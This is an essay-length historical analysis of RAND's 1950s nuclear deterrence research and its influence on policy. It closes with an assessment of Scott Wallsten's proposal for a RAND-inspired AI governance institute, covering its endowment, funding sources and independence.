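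Schelling also drew the more hopeful conclusion that if both sides fear a surprise attack, each benefits when the other feels secure. In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, which *Daedalus* reprinted in 2005, he proposed that countries could work with potential enemies to improve their own military position. This made arms control part of military policy, whereas it had usually seemed like a way of giving up some security in return for a promise.

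The model's accuracy depends on numbers that no one had measured, but its most useful results do not need exact values. Ellsberg's objection to unsheltered missiles holds as long as the missiles add much more to *b* than to *a*.

### How much retaliation is enough

By the late 1950s many people outside RAND, especially in the Army and Navy, favoured "minimum deterrence". They thought a small force that could certainly destroy some Soviet cities would be enough, and a larger one would be wasteful.

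Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen argued against this in RAND's 1959 memorandum on military posture. They took a typical version of the theory, in which retaliation would kill about ten million Soviet citizens. In a grave crisis, Soviet leaders might compare those deaths with the 150 million that a US first strike might cause. In the surprise-attack model, counting only deaths, *a* is 10 and *b* is 150, so the threshold is less than 7 percent. If retaliation would kill 100 million, the threshold is 67 percent. They concluded that the United States had to be able to threaten many times ten million deaths.

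They also thought that the United States should prepare to fight a nuclear war if deterrence failed, and so needed plans for attacking military forces as well as cities. But they noticed that some of their fellow opponents of minimum deterrence held two beliefs that were unlikely to both be true. These opponents believed that a Soviet surprise attack could do little to reduce American retaliation, and also that American bombers, striking second against an alerted enemy, could greatly reduce the damage the Soviet Union did.

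The memorandum recommended a larger strategic budget and expected the Air Force, which was RAND's client, to keep the major role. The Air Force had a large interest in both conclusions, but that is no reason to dismiss the argument, which stands up fairly well on its own terms. The Navy's submarines were well suited to minimum deterrence because their missiles were hard to destroy but too inaccurate for most military targets.

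### Kaufmann and counterforce

Kaufmann had become known at Princeton in 1954 for a critique of "massive retaliation", the Eisenhower administration's threat to answer aggression with nuclear attack at places of its own choosing. He argued that a deterrent threat has to be credible. The enemy must believe that the United States can carry it out, that the enemy would then lose more than it hoped to gain, and that the United States would carry it out. Once Soviet bombers could reach American cities, it was hard to convince the Soviets that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons to anything short of an attack on itself.

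At RAND, Kaufmann applied the same test to nuclear war. If the Soviet Union attacked American bomber bases and the United States destroyed Moscow in reply, Soviet leaders would have no reason to spare New York. He proposed that the United States attack Soviet bases and missiles, avoid cities as far as possible, and hold back a protected reserve to threaten the surviving cities, so Soviet leaders would have something to lose by continuing the war. Brodie had considered sparing cities in the early 1950s, so the idea was circulating at RAND before Kaufmann developed it into a strategy he could present to the Air Force.

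His plan could save tens of millions of lives, but only if Soviet leaders understood the restraint and showed the same restraint during a nuclear war. Many military targets were also close to cities, and the Air Force would have to know where the Soviet missiles were.

The surprise-attack model also shows that promising to spare cities conflicts with deterrence, because the promise reduces the harm Soviet leaders would expect from striking first. If *a* falls from 95 to 70, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.7. Ellsberg, citing Kahn, mentioned a way round this. The United States could threaten to devastate the Soviet Union if the Soviets struck first, and announce that in a war that began any other way it would attack only military forces and try to stop quickly. Soviet leaders would then be worse off striking first than being struck first, so they would wait even if they were certain that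 an American attack was coming. But after a Soviet first strike, the United States would have to carry out the threat and lose its own surviving cities in return. Ellsberg's scheme gave priority to preventing a war, rather than to limiting one that had already started, as Kaufmann did.

### Kahn's types of deterrence and civil defense

Herman Kahn took the possibility of war more literally than anyone else at RAND. By the time Air & Space Forces Magazine published an extract from his writing on deterrence, he had worked on weapons and strategy for eleven years and had advised the Gaither Committee, a government panel that studied civil defense.

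In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he divided deterrence into three types:

- Type I deters a direct attack on the United States, through the threat of retaliation.
- Type II deters extremely provocative acts, such as an invasion of western Europe, through the threat of an American first strike.
- Type III deters lesser provocations through limited responses that would make them unprofitable.

Type I deterrence requires a force that can survive an attack. Type II is harder because it requires an American president who might really start a nuclear war, knowing that the Soviet Union would retaliate with its surviving weapons. Kahn asked Americans how many American deaths they would accept to keep the country's promise to Europe. He reported that, after some discussion, most named a figure between 10 and 60 million. He reasoned that if a war would kill more than that, the promise was empty, and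 the Soviet Union would eventually realize this.

This was much of Kahn's case for civil defense. Shelters and evacuation would save lives if a war came by accident, and they would make the Type II threat more believable. Kahn published a table that matched numbers of American dead with the years the economy would need to recover, from 2 million dead and one year to 160 million dead and a hundred years. He wanted to show that these outcomes were all terrible but very different from one another. Wohlstetter agreed on this point, writing that defenses might mean 120 million survivors instead of 50 million in a badly planned attack, and that it would be wrong to call the difference unimportant.

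The recovery times were much less well supported than the casualty estimates. Nobody had seen a modern economy lose half its people in a few days, and Kahn had to assume that government, trade and public order would survive well enough for people to organise the rebuilding.

Kahn also imagined a device, the Doomsday Machine, to test what people wanted from a deterrent. It would automatically destroy all human life if its computer detected a Soviet nuclear attack. The machine would be frightening, hard to evade and perhaps cheap, so it would meet most of the usual requirements better than the Strategic Air Command did, but Kahn found that almost everyone rejected it. He took this to mean that people cared what happened if deterrence failed, and that a strategy with no plan beyond mutual destruction shared some of the machine's fault.

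Ellsberg shared the objections to Type II deterrence. A force good enough to make an American first strike attractive also gives the Soviet Union a reason to strike first. Civil defense can have the same effect, because shelters work best against a weakened enemy. If shelters cut the American loss from striking first from 60 to 30, but the loss from being struck first only from 100 to 80, the American threshold falls from 0.6 to about 0.38. A Soviet planner could reasonably conclude that the shelters were part of a plan to attack, even if the Americans had built them only as a precaution.

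### Schelling on threats and bargaining

Schelling had a different answer to the problem of threats that are not credible. He had been writing about bargaining since before his year at RAND, using examples from trade negotiations and family quarrels as well as wars. He thought most conflicts are partly cooperative, because both sides want to avoid the worst outcome. The zero-sum games RAND's mathematicians had studied leave out this shared interest.

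Suppose that an ally's territory is worth 10 to the United States, that the Soviet Union would gain 4 by taking it, and that each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. A threat of certain war is not credible, since the United States would lose 100 to save 10. Suppose instead that the United States responds in a way that creates a 5 percent risk of war, perhaps by sending troops into the area. Each side then loses 5 on average, which is less than the territory is worth to the United States but more than the Soviet Union would gain. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatening government can carry it out without deciding on war, by starting something that it might be unable to stop.

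The idea is disturbing because, in the same example, a country that makes twenty such threats has about a 64 percent chance of a war (1 − 0.95²⁰). Schelling wanted governments to understand that they were already taking such risks in every serious crisis, not to act recklessly.

He also studied how enemies can agree without talking. Two people who have to meet in New York but cannot communicate have a fair chance of finding each other, because both may think of the same obvious place. Similarly, countries in a limited war may settle on limits that stand out, such as a river or the rule that neither side uses nuclear weapons. "Only a few small nuclear weapons" is a much poorer limit, because there is no clear point where a few become many.

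### Leites and the rules of Soviet conduct

While most of these arguments put numbers on what Soviet leaders valued, Nathan Leites tried to find out how they thought. The rules in *The Operational Code of the Politburo*, his 1951 book on the writings of Lenin and Stalin, included pushing forward wherever the enemy is weak, retreating without shame in the face of superior strength, avoiding risking everything on an adventure, and assuming that the enemy intends to destroy you and will do it when he can. His much longer *A Study of Bolshevism* (1953) added a psychoanalytic explanation of the Bolshevik character as a reaction against the dreaminess and self-doubt of the old Russian intelligentsia.

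The first two rules are fairly reassuring for a deterrence theorist, since a leader who avoids adventures and retreats when faced with strength can be deterred. The third rule is not reassuring, because a leader who always expects an attack has a high value of *p*. Leites's work could therefore have supplied what the calculations lacked, but RAND's quantitative studies of SAC made little use of it.

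There were good reasons for caution. Lenin wrote to persuade people and win arguments inside his party, so his published words are an uncertain guide to his private reasoning, and an even less certain guide to his successors' reasoning. The rules are also compatible with almost any outcome, since a Soviet advance can be explained as exploiting weakness and a withdrawal as respecting strength. To make a prediction, an analyst would have to know how strong Soviet leaders thought the enemy was at the time. The psychoanalytic part is even harder to test.

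Other researchers at RAND relied more on current evidence. Herbert Dinerstein followed the debate about surprise attack that Soviet officers began in their own journals after Stalin's death in 1953. Constantin Melnik read reports of Soviet exercises in the army newspaper *Red Star*, and Wohlstetter used his findings. Generally only the attacker used nuclear weapons in these exercises, while many Western writers made the equally convenient assumption that only the defender would use them.

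### The objections

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician and game theorist at the University of Michigan, attacked the strategists in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). Philip Green's *Deadly Logic* (1966) had somewhat different targets but made several of the same complaints.

One objection was that deterrence theory assumes rational leaders. A frightened or badly informed government might not weigh *a* against *b*. The strategists could fairly reply that they had said this themselves. Wohlstetter wrote that "a deterrent strategy is aimed at a rational enemy" and spent much of his article on accidents and miscalculation. He also admitted that measures against deliberate attack, such as keeping more bombers ready, could make an accidental war more likely. Ellsberg wrote that deterrence might fail through, among other things, impulsive decisions or unauthorised action by subordinates. He argued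 that a wide gap between the costs of striking and of waiting helps even then, because it gives leaders more reason to control their forces carefully.

The reply works less well for the more ambitious theories, which require much more rationality than simple retaliation does. Kaufmann's war of restraint requires leaders to read subtle signals while missiles are landing on their country. Kahn's Type II deterrence depends on Soviet leaders judging correctly that an American president would accept tens of millions of deaths.

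Rapoport also objected to the probabilities. People can estimate the chance that a machine will fail because they have seen many machines fail, but nobody has observed enough nuclear crises to estimate how often they lead to war, so a figure such as 0.6 expresses an opinion. Ellsberg openly treated his probabilities as subjective. He defended crude models by complaining that officials who rejected them as too simple usually made their decisions with even simpler models that they had not written down. This is a good reason to use a model to find questions that a policy has overlooked, but it does not justify confidence in any particular answer.

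Both critics argued that the strategists' technical assumptions contained hidden value judgments. For example, someone has to decide how many deaths equal the loss of an ally, and whether Soviet deaths count as a harm or only as a means of deterrence. In the surprise-attack model, the United States improves matters by becoming able to kill more Soviet citizens. Rapoport thought people who reasoned this way for long enough would become unable to ask whether the threat was moral. Green thought the appearance of science protected the strategists' political views from ordinary debate.

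The strategists answered that studying a war was different from wanting one, and that somebody had to ask which policies made it less likely. In a 1964 reply, Wohlstetter added that the critics had greatly exaggerated the role of game theory in RAND's studies of actual forces. He was right about his own work, which relied on maps, costs and bomb damage. But neither answer addresses Green's point. Kahn could claim to be unusually open about values, since he published projected death tolls and asked people what they would accept. Readers found this the most shocking thing about him.

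*Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove* (Szalai, 2014) makes a later version of this criticism. It argues that the ideas had lasting influence less because they matched reality than because people could easily use them to tell a "scientific" and "rational" story. This probably describes the more speculative theories well, but it is less convincing about the vulnerability of SAC, which officers could check by looking at where their bombers were parked.

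The most damaging complaint was that the strategists assumed their opponent thought as they did. Wohlstetter had warned against one form of this mistake, coining the phrase "Western-preferred Soviet strategies" for plans in which the enemy attacks in the way the defense expects. But his own Soviet planner reasons much like a RAND analyst, searching methodically for the weakest of the six hurdles, comparing risks across several possible futures, and attacking if the calculation favors it.

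In his letter to Howard, Wohlstetter wrote that in the 1950s the Soviet bomber force had been even more concentrated and vulnerable than SAC, and that neither side had a second-strike capability. His article had compared a similar situation to a Western gun duel and called it "extremely unstable", yet neither side attacked. This is consistent with the surprise-attack model, because a low threshold does no harm as long as both sides think an attack is very unlikely. If that explanation is right, peace in those years depended on how the two governments saw each other. Brodie had firm opinions about this and Leites had a theory, but the analysts of the bomber force had no data on it.

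## How far RAND ran ahead of government, and what explains it

RAND's admirers are partly right that its researchers worked out ideas years before the government wanted them. That claim is easier to check than RAND's theories of deterrence, which nobody could test in a war. The lead ranged from a few weeks to about eight years, and in three of the four best-documented cases someone in government asked a question first.

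| Case | Who asked | Question asked | RAND's result | First official use | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Navy planners, then LeMay for the Army Air Forces | October 1945 | May 1946 | 1954 | After Sputnik, 1957–58 |
| Intercontinental missile | The secretary of defense, who ordered a review of missile programs | June 1953 | February 1954 | Early 1954 | 1955 |
| Bomber vulnerability | The Air Staff, which asked only where to put overseas bases | May 1951 | March 1953 | November 1953 | About 1959 |
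| Program budgeting | RAND's own cost analysts | After 1949 | December 1953 | 1961 | August 1965 |

"First official use" means the government started a program or changed its plans. The dates for wide adoption are approximate because policies usually spread gradually.

### The satellite study

The Navy thought of the satellite first. On 3 October 1945, a group of planners under Commander Harvey Hall in its Bureau of Aeronautics, who had been going through captured German rocket papers, proposed a test satellite. According to Perry (1962), *Origins of the USAF Space Program 1945-1956*, an official history, the group consulted a laboratory at the California Institute of Technology and three aircraft companies, including Douglas, which housed Project RAND. By early 1946 all four had concluded that a satellite could reach orbit fairly soon if somebody paid for it. The Navy estimated the cost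 at $5 million to $8 million, decided it could not pay this alone, and in March 1946 proposed a joint program to the Army Air Forces.

LeMay gave RAND only three weeks because air officers thought they would be in a weak position at a joint meeting on 14 May unless they could show they knew as much about space as the Navy. Douglas put 50 of its best scientists and engineers on the study, and they designed a four-stage rocket, weighing about 300,000 pounds at launch, to carry 500 pounds of instruments. LeMay presented the study at the meeting, and the board took no action. The catalogue entry for RAND's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946) mentions the Navy's proposal of March 1946 but omits the Navy's earlier work, which began in October. This makes the Navy's lead look smaller than it was.

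RAND was further ahead in seeing what a satellite would mean. In February 1947 James Lipp, who led its missile research, wrote unprompted that the world would regard the first country to achieve space travel as the leader in military and scientific technique. He asked readers to imagine the "consternation and admiration" Americans would feel if they suddenly discovered that another country had a satellite. Americans reacted much as he described when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957.

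Perry found that nearly everyone in the Air Force who saw the satellite proposals became an enthusiast, and he blamed the delay on cautious national goals, tight budgets and rivalry between the services. In late 1954 Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, told reporters that he had never heard of an American satellite program and would not care if the Soviet Union launched a satellite first. RAND had taken up the idea about eight years earlier, about seven months after the Navy. Also in 1954, the Air Force got permission to begin preliminary work on a reconnaissance satellite, which RAND had formally recommended in March.

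### How RAND changed the question about bombers

The Air Staff wanted to know where to build overseas bomber bases, and Wohlstetter's team changed the question to what would survive an attack. Others had already noticed the danger. According to Szalai, a February 1950 report warned that an enemy might attack the bases in Britain as Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor, and SAC had done its own studies. But he found that none of the earlier studies examined what it would take to build a force that could still do unacceptable damage after an attack.

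The best evidence that this was a real advance is a secret government study from the same months, which examined a closely related question and missed the danger to SAC's bases. President Truman had asked a subcommittee of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defense policy, to estimate how much direct injury the Soviet Union could do to the United States up to July 1955. The subcommittee reported in May 1953, two months after RAND's summary of the basing study, and the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* prints the summary of its report. As Szalai describes the findings, the members feared a mass attack on cities, not on SAC's bases, and recommended more forces for delivering nuclear weapons. If RAND was right, extra bombers on the same few bases would have helped very little.

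The Air Force accepted the argument within months but took years to act on most of it. The U.S. Air Force's *Vulnerability of SAC Bombers in Early 1960's*, a staff memorandum of February 1959, lists ground alert, dispersal and the hardening of some headquarters and air-defense centers as in progress. The Air Force was also testing an airborne alert, in which some bombers stay in the air. Embarrassment caused part of the delay. The service had argued for years that the Navy's aircraft carriers were too vulnerable to be worth their cost, and in October 1953 a general pointed out in an internal memorandum that the Navy could now say the same about SAC.

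The missile report was barely ahead of the government. The secretary of defense had ordered a review of missile programs in June 1953, and when Augenstein finished his report, the reviewers were ready to use it. RAND's work took effect fastest when officials were already about to make a decision.

### Program budgeting, which nobody had ordered

A traditional military budget lists what each service buys, under headings such as personnel, equipment and construction. A program budget groups spending by purpose, whichever service does the spending, and projects the cost several years ahead. Suppose the government wants to be able to destroy a certain set of targets after a Soviet attack, and either a bomber wing or a missile submarine could do it. With invented figures:

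| | Bomber wing | Missile submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 100 | 250 |
| Running costs per year | 60 | 20 |
| Total over five years | 400 | 350 |

In a traditional budget, the secretary of defense sees 100 for bombers under Air Force equipment and 250 for ships under Navy shipbuilding, so the bombers look much cheaper. The wages, fuel and bases for both are listed under other headings, mixed with those of every other unit. A program budget includes these costs in the total for each force and shows the two totals side by side.

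RAND came to program budgeting because it needed cost figures. After the first large systems analysis in 1949, its analysts found that Air Force accounts did not show how the cost of a B-47 force would compare with that of a B-52 force. David Novick, who ran RAND's cost analysis, eventually proposed that the Air Force rearrange its whole budget. RAND's published timeline of its own achievements dates this to 1952 and credits RAND with the first program budget for the Air Force. Novick's account in *Origin and History of Program Budgeting* (1966) is more reliable. He dated his proposal to 3 December 1953 and recalled that the Air Force received it with "something less than complete enthusiasm".

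Hounshell says more bluntly that the Air Force rejected these methods, probably because a budget arranged by purpose makes it easy to compare Air Force bombers with Navy submarines. But the Air Force did nothing to stop RAND from working on the idea, and Novick and his colleagues kept writing about it for seven years.

The idea was not new either, as Novick admitted. During the war he had worked at the War Production Board, which divided scarce steel, copper and aluminum among military and civilian uses. Its staff learned that the roller bearings for the 2,000th B-17 bomber might matter less than those for a hospital refrigerator. From late 1942 they allocated metal by purpose, across all the services, and planned 16 quarters ahead. In 1959 Donaldson Brown, a retired finance chief of General Motors, brought Novick the company's 1924 budget procedures, which were very similar. RAND's contribution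 was to adapt an industrial and wartime practice to nuclear forces and have it ready when somebody wanted it.

McNamara came to the Pentagon from the Ford Motor Company in 1961 and wanted to make choices that the services had previously made for themselves. Even then the change was limited. *Program Budgeting* (Novick, 1962) reported that the new budgeting process had significantly affected financial management but left the traditional fiscal process "relatively unchanged". Congress still appropriated money under the old headings.

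In August 1965 President Johnson extended the system to all federal departments and agencies. RAND veterans moved from the Pentagon to the Bureau of the Budget to install it, and Hounshell notes that they also used RAND's methods to rein in parts of Johnson's anti-poverty program. Novick warned in 1966 that identifying what each agency was trying to achieve would be one of the main difficulties, which was the specification problem again. By 1971 the civilian agencies were free to drop the system, while the Pentagon kept a version of it for decades. Defense may have suited it better because several forces could do the same job, while it is much less clear what purpose civilian programs such as national parks and school lunches share.

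### Others working on the same problems

Civilians outside RAND also studied nuclear war, and some worked much faster. In 1954 James Killian, the president of MIT, assembled a panel for Eisenhower on the danger of surprise attack. According to MIT, its 42 engineers and scientists held 307 meetings between September 1954 and February 1955, more than two every working day, and had unrestricted access to every defense project. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, they recommended that the National Security Council give the Air Force's intercontinental missile the highest national priority. By August the council was reviewing the agencies' responses one by one, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955).

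RAND never had such a direct route to the president. But the panel mostly judged existing programs, including a missile program that RAND had helped start a year earlier. Five months is enough time for experienced people to decide which of several proposals to fund, but probably not to discover that everyone has been asking the wrong question, which took Wohlstetter's team most of two years.

The Gaither committee of 1957 is a poor comparison because it had close ties to RAND. H. Rowan Gaither, its first chairman, had helped set up RAND and chaired its board. Wohlstetter and Kahn both advised the committee, and its first concern was the vulnerability of SAC. Its report is evidence that RAND's argument had reached the White House, four years after it reached the Air Force, rather than evidence that a second group of experts had independently come to the same conclusion.

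The universities are a better test of whether these ideas needed RAND. Brodie had made the case for deterrence at Yale before RAND had any strategists. In 1954, when he was at RAND and William Kaufmann was at Princeton, both men published essays in favour of limited war. *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), an undergraduate thesis that relies here on Fred Kaplan's history, recounts that Brodie later read Kaufmann's essay, forgot that it had first appeared two years earlier, and accused him of plagiarism. Brodie had been Kaufmann's mentor, so their work was not fully independent, but the episode suggests that the idea did not need RAND. Nor did much of the theory of arms control, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out in a 1961 book. *Expertise, Ideas, and Making Foreign Policy* (Gavin, 2020) connects that book with a faculty seminar at Harvard and MIT, though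 Schelling had by then spent a year at RAND.

The British were early too. Li credits the concept of limited war to Basil Liddell Hart, a retired army captain, who proposed it before nuclear weapons existed and later called unlimited atomic war "mutually suicidal". In 1952 the British chiefs of staff, who had no RAND to advise them, recommended relying more heavily on nuclear deterrence, partly to save money. This was before Eisenhower took office and adopted a similar policy.

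The general ideas therefore came from many places. But the universities could not have produced the basing study, which required secret facts about bases and aircraft, and people who could spend three years working on them.

### The imitators

Independence, money and access to secrets do not fully explain RAND's lead, because other research organizations had them too. The Army set up the Operations Research Office in 1948 and had Johns Hopkins University run it. The Navy kept its wartime analysts together at MIT, in a group that later became part of the Center for Naval Analyses. In 1956 several universities founded the Institute for Defense Analyses, which worked for the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three had government money and security clearances, but Hounshell judges that no imitator could match RAND in producing new knowledge, in its effect on the social sciences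 or in its influence on policy.

This is the most useful comparison for finding out what caused RAND's success, but it is weaker than it looks. Hounshell researched RAND and had not studied the other organisations in similar depth. Bruce Smith's 1966 book listed many institutes that RAND had inspired, but Green complained that it left their work, support and power "totally unexplored". Nuclear strategy is also more famous than most of what the others did, so their successes are easier to overlook. In 1951, for example, researchers at the Army's office studied Black and white soldiers serving together and recommended that the Army integrate its units, which helped to end segregation there.

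In 1961, after the Army tried to take more control of its office's work, Johns Hopkins gave up the contract and a new corporation replaced the office. Collbohm won a similar quarrel with the Air Force a year later because the Air Force had come to depend on RAND, so RAND's independence was partly a result of its success as well as a cause.

### Weighing the explanations

A comparison between RAND's own departments is in some ways cleaner, because they had the same charter, client and contract. Electronics had a much larger budget than Economics, but Hounshell writes that it never distinguished itself as some of the other departments did. The companies it hired already had excellent engineers in the field, whereas the economists and mathematicians were applying new methods to problems hardly anyone had studied.

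This supports the view that RAND benefited from a new field with easy first results. The basing study took a lot of work, but its central argument was simple. Szalai quotes the RAND mathematician Edward Quade, who recalled that Wohlstetter gave about ninety briefings and nobody ever asked about the model. It was enough to compare the time bombers needed to leave with the warning they would get. RAND was the first to make this comparison thoroughly, so that easy result was no longer available to later researchers.

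Artificial intelligence is a useful check because RAND's rivals in that field had similar funding. By a count that Hounshell cites, the military paid for about three-quarters of American research in the field between 1954 and 1964. RAND and the Carnegie Institute of Technology together formed one of the four leading centers; the others were MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute. RAND's record was excellent, but it shared the lead, which it had held alone in game theory and systems analysis.

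Talent is harder to separate from timing. RAND had very good people, but it was hiring in the late 1940s, when many scientists had just finished war work and few other employers would pay an economist to think about bombers. The Institute for Defense Analyses started ten years later and had to compete with RAND for staff. Talent alone also doesn't explain the kind of work RAND did, because Brodie, Kaufmann and Schelling were just as able at their universities, where they wrote essays and theory.

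Having a rich client, the Air Force, did more for RAND's influence than for the quality of its work. According to Szalai, Eisenhower's first three-year plan was to give the Air Force 47 percent of defense appropriations, the Navy 29 percent and the Army 22 percent. The Air Force would also carry out Eisenhower's threat of massive retaliation. A study of where to base its bombers therefore bore on national strategy in a way that an equally good study of Army supply did not.

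The contract terms explain why unwanted work survived. RAND studied satellites for eight years before the United States had a space program, and program budgeting for seven years after the Air Force rejected it. A contractor that had to sell each study separately would probably have dropped both. But the terms do not explain why the ideas were good, since the Electronics Department had the same freedom and did less with it.

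Timing and a new field probably explain most of the difference between RAND and its imitators, which had neither. RAND's later history fits this explanation. Its charter stayed the same after the early 1960s, but it never again dominated a subject as it had nuclear strategy. This evidence is weaker because by then many of its strategists had gone to work for McNamara and its close partnership with the Air Force had ended.

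### Whether the ideas drove policy

Some historians doubt that RAND's head start mattered much, because they doubt that officials acted on its ideas. Bruce Kuklick, in *Blind Oracles* (2006), argued that strategists mostly supplied justifications for policies that leaders had chosen for other reasons. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), explained much of American nuclear policy in the period by the political problem of Germany's place in Europe, which hardly appears in RAND's calculations.

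Their case is strong for the 1950s. Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons largely because the Korean War had been so expensive and he wanted to cut the budget. RAND's strategists thought this policy unwise, but he kept it for eight years. SAC's officers accepted that their bombers were vulnerable and concluded that SAC should strike first. When Robert Sprague, the deputy head of the Gaither committee, raised the danger with LeMay, LeMay reportedly said he would attack as soon as he saw the Soviet Union preparing to. Sprague objected that this was not national policy, and LeMay answered, "It's my policy". The story comes from Kaplan, but it agrees with what Szalai found in SAC's written comments on the basing study.

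If that was how SAC's commander thought, the claim in RAND's timeline that the basing study moved the United States from a first-strike to a second-strike posture is much too strong. The timeline also credits the team with recommending that bombers be refuelled in the air, which the Air Force chose against the team's advice.

Politicians also took the ideas that suited them. Kennedy's 1960 campaign drew on RAND's research and researchers to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The gap did not exist, so RAND's influence was real but supported a mistake. Program budgeting had been available since 1953, but it became policy only when a secretary of defense wanted more control over the services. A sceptic can fairly say that officials chose among the strategists' ideas to support what they already wanted to do.

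But the sceptics' argument is less convincing for the Air Force's 1953 decision. The service did not want to admit that its bombers were easy targets, and its officers worried openly about what the Navy and Congress would say. Even so, the Air Force's senior council ruled in October that all Air Staff planning must take the vulnerability of its bases into account, and ordered a program to harden them. Officers accepted an argument that hurt their interests, which is strong evidence of influence. Wohlstetter had feared that "we would convince everybody intellectually, but that nothing would get done", and this fear was partly borne out.

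The written record makes this hard to judge. Wohlstetter said in an interview that a researcher who wants to change policy should let the decision-maker believe the idea was his own, and that RAND had deliberately obscured its role. Official documents may therefore understate that role, while RAND's anniversary publications overstate it.

Whether the influence did any good is also a separate question. Gavin points out that Schelling's ideas helped prepare the arms control treaties of the following decades, and that his theory of sending signals through limited violence helped inspire the bombing of North Vietnam. Gavin asks whether one would give up the treaties to undo the bombing, but doesn't answer.

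### What would have happened without RAND

Green saw no reason to believe that only RAND could have produced its innovations. He was clearly right about satellites. Four other groups of engineers, including the Navy's own, were working on the problem by early 1946, and lack of money held the program back more than lack of studies. He was probably right about the missile, since von Neumann's committee was already meeting and had much the same information as Augenstein.

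It is less certain whether program budgeting would have happened without RAND. McNamara knew how car companies planned and might have introduced something similar without help, but he would have had to design it in office. RAND gave him a finished method, a textbook and people who had spent years on it. Without these, the change would most likely have come later and been cruder.

RAND probably made the most difference on the vulnerability of bombers to surprise attack. The government's committee overlooked the problem in 1953. Killian's panel took up surprise attack the next year and would perhaps have found the weakness by 1955 without RAND. In that case, RAND gave the Air Force about a two-year head start. The Soviet Union did not attack in those years, and there is no evidence that it would have attacked a less careful SAC, so it is impossible to say how much the head start mattered.

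## Money, clients and access in an AI safety institute

The Air Force paid RAND, asked for its advice and held most of the secrets its strategists needed. An independent AI safety institute would have to get money, clients and information from different sources. Foundations and AI companies have the money. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, hold the technical secrets, and both they and governments have the power to act on advice. The institute could probably raise enough money, but it would have much more trouble finding a client that needed its work. It would also have only as much access to the companies as they allowed.

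### Wallsten's proposal

*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for an institute inspired by RAND. Scott Wallsten runs the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. He argues that people who discuss how to govern AI have no shared concepts comparable to deterrence or second-strike capability. Even "AI safety" has at least four meanings: making systems pursue the goals their developers intend, testing models for dangerous abilities, making deployed systems reliable, and designing institutions to govern AI. He wants a small group to spend a decade or more developing better concepts and finding out which policies work.

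The institute would have ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers and 20 to 30 visitors a year. At full size, it would cost about $11.6 million a year, of which $4.8 million would go directly to research. Every year it would assess whether AI companies' safety policies constrain them. It would also build formal models of competition between developers, write scenarios for regulators and study governance failures after they happen.

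Wallsten based much of the design on the failures of other institutions. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute, a leading center for research on AI risk, in April 2024, even though the institute still had donors. The Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely fund, tends toward consensus and avoids work that would make its funders uncomfortable. He therefore wants a freestanding institute with an irrevocable endowment of $250 million, which the AI companies might pay. Donors would have no board seats and no veto. He would put the institute far from Washington and Brussels to keep its scholars from being drawn into the politics they study. It would have no access to companies' private models or training data.

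At 5 percent a year, the endowment would provide $12.5 million, slightly more than the institute needs. To cover the costs forever, though, its investments would have to earn about 4.6 percent a year above inflation. If they earned 4 percent above inflation, the endowment would have to be about $290 million.

Wallsten's budget appendix is more cautious than his main text. It assumes no endowment income and favors a mix of donations, government grants, membership fees and a partial endowment. An endowment of $50 million would cover about a fifth of the costs. He has good reason to be cautious. His main model is the Santa Fe Institute, an independent center for the study of complex systems, whose founders hoped for a $300 million endowment. Forty years later, it runs on $9 million to $11 million a year and often has a deficit.

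The order of fundraising is a bigger problem. Wallsten would start with a few million dollars from two or three AI companies and one or two foundations, then use the early research to attract the endowment. So the companies would have the most leverage while the founders were choosing the first scholars and questions, which is when Wallsten thinks outsiders influence an institution most. A study that embarrassed a likely donor could cost the institute tens of millions of dollars. RAND had its $10 million, roughly $180 million at today's prices, before it published anything. An AI institute would be safer with the whole endowment committed at the start, but donors would then have to trust people who had not yet produced any work.

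### Wallsten's own objections

Wallsten gives several reasons why his plan might be a mistake:

- Rules for AI development may favour large companies, which can best afford to comply.
- Controlling AI may require control over chips, networks and software in general. American export controls have not stopped smugglers from getting at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips into China since April 2025.
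- Governments might do better to adapt existing institutions, such as aviation regulators and arms control inspectorates.
- Several overlapping bodies might work better than one.
- AI may not pose a single problem that an institute could define. Standards bodies, markets and a patchwork of laws brought some order to the internet without anyone working out a strategy in advance.

He replies that somebody would still have to study the questions most of these objections raise, and that $12 million a year is a small risk compared with needing the research in ten years and not having it. This reasonably answers the worry that the institute might prove unnecessary, but it does not show that the institute would be useful.

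He argues that AI research should begin in one institute rather than several, because nuclear strategy came mainly from one and spread from there. But several universities also produced the general ideas, and RAND was indispensable mainly for the basing study. This suggests that several small groups could work on the concepts, while one larger institute does the studies that need years of work and inside information.

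Wallsten also warns that institutions drift towards questions that are easy to measure. He thinks RAND avoided this because a single aim, minimising the chance of a catastrophic war, guided all its programs. But Paxson's bombing study had no such aim, and RAND did better once it turned to smaller questions. An AI institute could probably start without a single guiding aim, as long as it picked narrow questions whose answers would change a large decision.

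### An endowment without a client

An endowed institute would be hard to silence, but officials could easily ignore it. The Air Force had asked RAND about its bases, so Air Force staff had to work out a reply even when they disliked RAND's answer. Nobody would have asked Wallsten's institute for its studies. He would have one senior person follow the political calendar and get papers to the right officials before a decision, and editors make the research readable. These are sensible ideas, but officials would still receive the institute's papers among many others.

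Wallsten thinks the founders should revise or abandon the institute's design if its research has not informed a single policy decision, regulation or corporate choice after five years. But if nobody was using the research, the founders would find out only after the institute had spent perhaps $40 million.

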